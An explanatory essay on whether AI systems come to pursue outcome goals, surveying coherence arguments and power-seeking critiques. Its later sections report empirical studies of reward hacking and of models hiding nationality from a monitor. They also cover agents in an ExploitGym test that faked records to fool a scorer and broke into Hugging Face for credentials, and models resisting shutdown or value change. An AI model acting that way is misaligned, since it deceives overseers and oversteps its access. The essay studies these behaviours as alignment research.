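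This reply works only if someone takes the profit, the pupils can't replace their losses, and prices depend on who has money. If the teacher hands out a fresh 1,000 every morning, the funny prices can continue indefinitely. A pupil could also save all term to set every price to 69 on the last day. Competition would favour this pupil for as long as the saving lasted, so it selects for keeping resources rather than for any particular final goal. That is enough to worry people who fear power-seeking, because this pupil also accumulates money.

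The effort of being consistent can outweigh the benefit, though. A commenter in *Agency and Coherence* imagined a race between a coherent agent that takes 1 unit of time per step and an agent that takes 0.99 but acts incoherently on 1% of steps. The faster agent wins on average in races of up to 68 steps. This figure makes sense if a single incoherent step loses the race, because the chance of avoiding one is 50.5% over 68 steps (0.99^68) and just under 50% over 69. The commenter added that the calculation no longer applies once coherent agents can exploit the others.

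The strength of the competition argument for AI systems depends on how long their tasks are, how many resources consistency takes, and whether winners keep what they gain. Developers and customers also decide which systems continue to run. They might drop a system that gets results by unacceptable means, and competition would then favour systems with preferences about how they get results.

### Distant goals

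A commenter on Ngo's post argued that the more distant an agent's goal is, the more the agent will seem to care about states of the world, because most of its actions will be means to the goal and we will see fewer preferences about how it gets there. Ngo replied that the same would be true if the "states" extended over time. An author who wants readers for a thousand years has a distant goal, but the state of the world at any one moment can't satisfy it. The argument therefore supports expecting outcome goals in general, but not specifically goals about final states.

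It also assumes that preferences about the route stay small compared with the goal. Suppose the on/off machine gives a prize worth 1 if the agent presses 1 at every step after switching it on, and the agent also values each press of 0 at 0.1:

| Digits to press | Value of the prize | Value of pressing 0 throughout | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | goes for the prize |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | goes for the prize |
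| 11 | 1 | 1.1 | presses 0 |

The agent appears to care only about the prize on the shorter runs, but on the longest run its preference about the route outweighs the prize because the disutility of ignoring that preference has added up. So a longer route can make such preferences matter more. An absolute rule against some act also doesn't weaken as the route gets longer.

The distance argument is more convincing when the distant goal is worth far more to the agent than everything it cares about along the way. We would then expect the agent to sacrifice those other concerns whenever they conflicted with the goal. Whether AI systems will have goals like that is an empirical question. The commenter saw the argument as a reason to consider agents that choose whatever actions people approve of, since people could then supply preferences about how the goal is reached.

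### Whether the arguments are circular

Shah's critics sometimes describe coherence as effectiveness at bringing about future outcomes. A commenter replying to Yudkowsky objected that this makes it partly circular to conclude that coherent agents pursue outcomes. Coherence arguments usually start with an agent that satisfies its *own* preferences well. If the agent doesn't want to bring about future outcomes, failing to do so isn't a mistake.

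Arguments that use the word "stupid" can have the same problem. A reader told Ngo that we obviously don't expect a superintelligent AI system to be predictably stupid. The reader thought such a system's goals might depend on more than states, but couldn't depend on histories in just any way, because that would allow visibly stupid systems. Ngo answered that violating the axioms is predictably stupid only for agents with certain types of goal, and might be the best strategy for an agent that follows moral rules.

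The charge of circularity doesn't defeat Yudkowsky's argument about training, because there the developers' grades supply the standard. An agent that gets bad grades changes during training whether or not it was satisfying its own preferences. But outcomes then enter the argument as a fact about what developers reward. Each of the other arguments also relies on facts about the world:

| Source of outcome goals | What has to be true |
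|---|---|
| Repair | Systems start with preferences about outcomes, and they or their makers can find and fix conflicts |
| Training | Developers grade results, and systems come to value the kind of result that earns good grades |
| Competition | Systems compete for resources they can keep, and consistency is worth its cost |
| Distance | Systems have distant goals that outweigh their preferences about the route |

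Even consistency may not come automatically with intelligence. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that engineers who want to build AI agents will have to give them capacities aimed at consistency and unity of purpose, by design or through training. If he is right, how coherent a system becomes will depend partly on how much effort its makers put into those capacities.

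### How much power an agent would want

Thorstad argues that even if AI systems come to have outcome goals, this wouldn't establish what people who expect catastrophe need to show, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain aims so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. It is much stronger than the claim that power would be useful to these agents, or even that they would seek some of it. Most people seek money, for example, but very few seek permanent control over everyone else.

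A simple calculation shows what the stronger claim requires. Suppose seizing control would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal from 50% to 90%:

| Value of the goal | Disvalue of disempowering people | Expected gain from seizing control | Seizes control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | no |
| 10 | 3 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | yes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 | yes |

The agent in the middle row gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting. The agent in the last row cares about disempowerment but values its goal so highly that this concern makes no difference, which he calls rapid swamping. All three agents can have purely outcome goals, since human disempowerment is itself an outcome. So even an agent that cares only about outcomes needn't seek power over people.

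Thorstad uses this to question arguments that start from misalignment. An AI system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned in the sense that we wouldn't want it to have that goal, but it isn't a threat to humanity. He argues that training may well produce flawed goals, but that we need a reason to expect flaws as severe as those in the last two rows.

He also doubts that Turner's theorems provide one. He thinks that they mainly concern whether an agent would avoid shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources to the detriment of others. Even an agent that wants to keep its options open may not want this enough to cause a catastrophe.

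His most inventive objection replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Suppose, for example, that "off" on the on/off machine leads to a toy screen where the agent can finish with any of eight pictures. Eight final screens now follow "off" and two follow "on", so only 20% of utility functions over final screens favour "on".

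If we trust the count, we could make AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland. We could reply that a sensible agent wouldn't care which sheep it was counting, but then we are no longer giving all reward functions equal weight. Turner would probably accept unequal weights, since he expected real goals to be highly structured and to favour power for that reason. The dispute is then about which structured goals training produces.

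Thorstad thinks we can expect better than a random draw. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think it is just luck that they aren't swapped. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of permutations in which he would choose a crime, without making him much more likely to commit one. He argues that a superintelligent agent with imperfect training could likewise learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

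This reply needs empirical support too, because being able to learn what people value is different from coming to value it. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. But GPT-4o is an old model, and Thorstad tested its answers, not its actions. A system that has learned to give the right answer in conversation might act differently in a long task where training has rewarded it only for the result.

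## What language-model agents trained on transcripts come to pursue

Thorstad tested only what GPT-4o wrote, and text is also most of what a language model's training scores. Developers rarely see everything that follows from a model's work. They score a transcript, which records what the model wrote, including its commands to tools and the results that came back. Sometimes they also check the files it left behind. This *transcript-level feedback* takes several forms:

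| Training | What the grader examines | A way to score well without doing the job |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | An answer, which a person or another model compares with a rival answer | Tell users what they want to hear |
| Checkable answers | The final answer, or the results of running the model's code on tests | Write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs |
| Agent training with tools | The transcript of many steps, and sometimes the resulting files or environment | Write easy tests for one's own code |

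In preference training, developers usually train a second model to predict the comparisons and use its predictions as scores. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) discusses all three ways of cheating in the table. They are examples of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it.

On the on/off machine, a transcript would be a list of the buttons the agent pressed and the screens it saw, which is the action-observation history. Shah's construction shows that, for any behaviour, there is a way of scoring these lists that rewards it. So knowing that training assigned scores to transcripts tells us little about an agent's goal. We also need to know which transcripts scored well and what else they had in common.

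### Four explanations for the same good record

Suppose developers train an agent to fix bugs in payroll software. It edits the program, runs some tests and writes a final message, and by the end of training it nearly always scores well. It may have learned to pursue:

- a certain kind of transcript, such as one that ends with a convincing report of success
- the grader's score, whatever the grader looks at
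- the real result, a program that pays people correctly
- nothing further, because editing, testing and reporting are just habits

The agent can fix the bug or fail to, and can report either success or failure. The table gives 1 to each case that has the property named at the top of the column:

| What happened | Transcript reports success | Pass from a grader that reads the report | Pass from a grader that tests the program | Program works |
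|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, reported as fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed, reported as not fixed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not fixed, reported as fixed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not fixed, reported as not fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every training run falls in the top or bottom row, the four columns are identical, and more runs of the same kind won't help us tell the goals apart. The middle rows separate a goal about the report from a goal about the program. If the agent knows that the bug is still there and reports success anyway, it isn't just trying to produce a working program.

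The grader's score is harder to isolate as a goal, because it always matches either the report or the program. We have to change what the grader checks and make sure the agent knows. If the agent takes more care over the program when told the grader will test it, and less when told the grader will only read the report, it is probably pursuing the score. We could also let the agent edit the grader's tests, so that it can pass without fixing the program or writing a convincing report.

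The table has no column for habits because an agent that acts from habit doesn't prefer one row to another. We can test for a habit by blocking the agent's usual route. An agent with a goal will look for another way to reach it, while an agent with only a habit will keep doing what it usually does or stop.

Switching a language model off ends its transcript, as in the version of the on/off machine where "off" ends the run. Most utility functions over action-observation histories favour "on" in that version, so we can't assume that an agent will accept shutdown just because it cares only about its transcript.

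### Asking models what they prefer

One way to look for goals is to ask. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and made them choose one. By repeating each question with the options in both orders, they estimated how often a model would choose x over y. They then fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to each description, using

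P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If two means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better description 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the larger models' choices better than the smaller ones'. The larger models also produced fewer cycles. For the largest, less than 1% of sets of three descriptions formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices, where 2 of the 8 equally likely patterns are circular.

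Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. In each of 20 scenarios, two starting situations could lead to either of two endings. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a start with a 70% chance of the good ending should be worth 0.7. Larger models came closer to this pattern, but it disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

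The researchers conclude that these models have value systems. Of the four explanations, their results best support goals about real outcomes, since a utility function over states of the world fits the answers well. But the researchers chose this goal domain when they wrote the questions. Every option described a state, so the answers could not show whether a model also had preferences about how that state came about. Each answer was also text, the kind of thing training had scored. A model that had learned a consistent way of answering such questions would produce the same data, even if it never acted to bring those states about.

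The wording may also matter. GPT-4o's choices seemed to imply that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. When a critic reran experiments of this kind with a more explicitly worded question, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between countries and between religions. Critics also noticed that models sometimes pick "A" whichever option comes first. One of the researchers replied that people do the same when they are indifferent and have to choose, and that averaging over both orders correctly records this as indifference, which answers the objection about order but not the one about wording.

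### Questions about shutdown and changed values

The same study asked models to rate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to losing strong preferences. The study describes this as a decline in corrigibility, but notes that the finding doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

The written shutdown problems in Cullen and colleagues' experiments come closer to a choice with consequences. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models usually gave something up to influence their shutdown. But each problem stated how good the work would be in each case, so a model might have done this because it thought its task was to raise the expected score. We could test this by giving the models the same problems with an instruction that shutting down on request matters more than the score. If they stopped making the trade, their earlier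 answers would reflect how they interpreted the prompt rather than a lasting aim to keep running. If they still made it, the prompt would be a less likely explanation, though we still couldn't tell whether they were pursuing the score, the work or more time.

### Comparing answers with actions

Later research confirms that models' answers are consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes, concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting, with a minimum of 88.9%. The paper then used the rankings in experiments on behaviour, and its title describes a "utility-behavior gap".

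*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) argues for studying models' choices between real tasks. It criticises an earlier experiment that claimed to reveal preferences but only described a more detailed hypothetical, with no sign that the model thought the choice was real. It also cites one study that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences, and another in which models agreed almost perfectly about their stated values but often acted differently. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose actions with uncertain outcomes. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions substantially better than stated preferences did.

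Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that their theory is hard to apply to language models. A shopper chooses goods that fit a budget, then receives them. In tests of language models, the prompt stands in for the budget and the generated text for the goods, so a model that chooses "A" has only written a letter. The survey adds that results change with the prompt, the model version and the subject, and shouldn't count as evidence of a stable utility function.

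The gap between a model's answers and its actions makes it more likely that the answers are consistent because the model learned to write them that way, but it doesn't rule out goals about the world. A model might care about an outcome without noticing that its actions affect it, or care more about finishing its current task.

### How hard models try

In one of the tasks Everitt and colleagues used to measure goal-directedness, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and measurements were typically off by 10% of the block's height. The model could measure as often as it liked, and averaging four measurements would halve the error.

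All eight models tended to measure less in larger tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before building its towers. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still far below what its measuring skills allowed.

On a task where they had to plan and then build two towers despite random errors and distracting text, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to the maximum for goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable property of a model.

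This is evidence that these models did not pursue the assigned result as well as they could. Either a habit of keeping work short or a goal of producing a brisk, tidy transcript would explain the missing measurements. The researchers mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short. The models might also have been pursuing a score and expected a grader to care about speed. We could separate these explanations by telling the model either that the grader counts only the height of the tower or that it also deducts points for long transcripts. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be more thorough.

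The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested on grids also showed signs of both a goal and a habit. It still performed well when they changed a grid without making it harder, which a fixed routine of moves would not explain. But it took detours to pick up useless keys, which could come from a learned habit or from a belief that the keys would be useful later.

### Training on approval instead of later results

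The experiments in *MONA* vary what training rewards while keeping the grader the same. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it as well as its own. At step i, it favours the action that gives the highest expected value of

r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits an action only with

r_i + A_i

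where A_i is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the results, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer at the time.

In the main example, a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader checks that the tests are correct, but not that they are thorough, and then scores the program by how many of them it passes. Suppose the scores are as follows:

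| Tests the model writes | Score for tests | Score for program | Total, for ordinary training | Score that MONA credits to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Simple | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours simple tests because they make the second step easier. MONA gives no extra reward for simple tests, but it doesn't push the model towards thorough ones here either.

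Farquhar and colleagues ran ordinary training and MONA ten times each on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Models given ordinary training wrote simple tests and programs that passed them, but the programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. Models trained with MONA wrote programs that scored lower on the models' own tests but higher on the separate ones, although both methods used the same grader.

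In a second experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend based on the rewrite alone. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while a positive or negative cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the rewrite's tone. One Welsh applicant's rewritten application described her finances favourably, while an otherwise identical English applicant's noted that her income left "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA decided about as accurately as the other information allowed, and changing the applicant's nationality had little effect on its decisions.

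In both experiments, ordinary training produced a model that gave up the intended result to earn a higher measured score. This could reflect a goal about the score or a habit of writing simple tests or tactful hints, which training would strengthen whether or not the model represented the score. A mistake in the loan experiment suggests that at least part of the behaviour was habit. The researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still didn't mention it openly and still hid it in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. To test more directly for a goal about the score, we could tell the trained programming model that the grader will now use its own tests, and see whether the model starts writing thorough ones.

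The researchers also tried basing approval on results. They passed a rewritten application to a fixed copy of a model and scored the resulting loan decision, rather than judging whether the application looked good. The hidden hints came back, even though training still credited only the current step. If approval depends on results, an agent can earn it by any means that produces those results, including means the overseer doesn't notice.

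MONA has limits even when approval is independent of results. It doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that simply recognises each test. The agent can also benefit from misleading the overseer about whether a step is useful, and it will tend to miss good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous Go move by the program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players at the time. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and propose it for much more capable ones. Their experiments with language models had only two steps, and in the programming task they prompted the model to start out as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

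### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains the most detailed evidence about the aims of the agents in Yudkowsky's example, the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by accident, and agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But after reading the paper about the test, they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had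 used the specified weakness. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer did no such check. An agent with an impossible task therefore had these options:

| What the agent could do | Uses the specified weakness? | Actual result | Result the agents expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report that the task is impossible | no | fail | fail |
| Submit the calculated flag | no | pass | fail |
| Submit the calculated flag with a faked record | no | pass | pass |

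Many agents put great effort into making the last option possible, when submitting the flag would have been enough. They were responding to what they thought the scorer would see. They attacked Hugging Face partly in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked. METR used an AI system to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several:

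| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records of other runs for about 30%.

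These findings are stronger evidence than any of the experiments above that the agents had a goal about the score. An agent that wanted only to complete the task as intended would have had no use for a faked record. A fixed habit can't easily explain the variety of new methods the agents found when the usual route failed. The findings also fit poorly with a goal about the transcript for its own sake. In the cases METR saw, agents that discussed tampering with their transcripts always said they wanted to fool the scorer. They showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too.

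Getting a pass from the scorer is an outcome goal, even if the agents thought they had to fake a record of their actions to do so. This goal also gave them reason to seek access to computers and credentials, as we would expect from the argument about instrumental convergence.

The agents also cared about more than their own scores. Some set up scripts to report on the scorer to other agents after their own runs had ended, too late for the information to help their own scores. Others agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, though several of these agents thought they had already lost their chance to pass, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. One agent deleted its script just before submitting because it put the risk of failure at perhaps more than 20% and the possible benefit at less than 5%. The agents may have valued the whole group's success,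 or may have had a general habit of helping whoever asked.

METR's investigators didn't have time to check the labels behind these figures in detail, and agents' written reasoning may not fully reflect what drove them. The 100 agents had all joined an attack, so they aren't representative of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The investigation also didn't cover how this behaviour arose in training. The interest in the scorer could be a lasting goal or a response to a test that had a pass mark and couldn't be passed honestly.

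Researchers could test what agents pursue by giving them the same impossible tasks and changing only the description of the scoring. Agents that want to pass should submit the calculated flag when told that nobody will read the transcript, and lose interest in faking a record when told that there is no scorer. Agents that want to do the task as intended should report in both cases that it can't be done.
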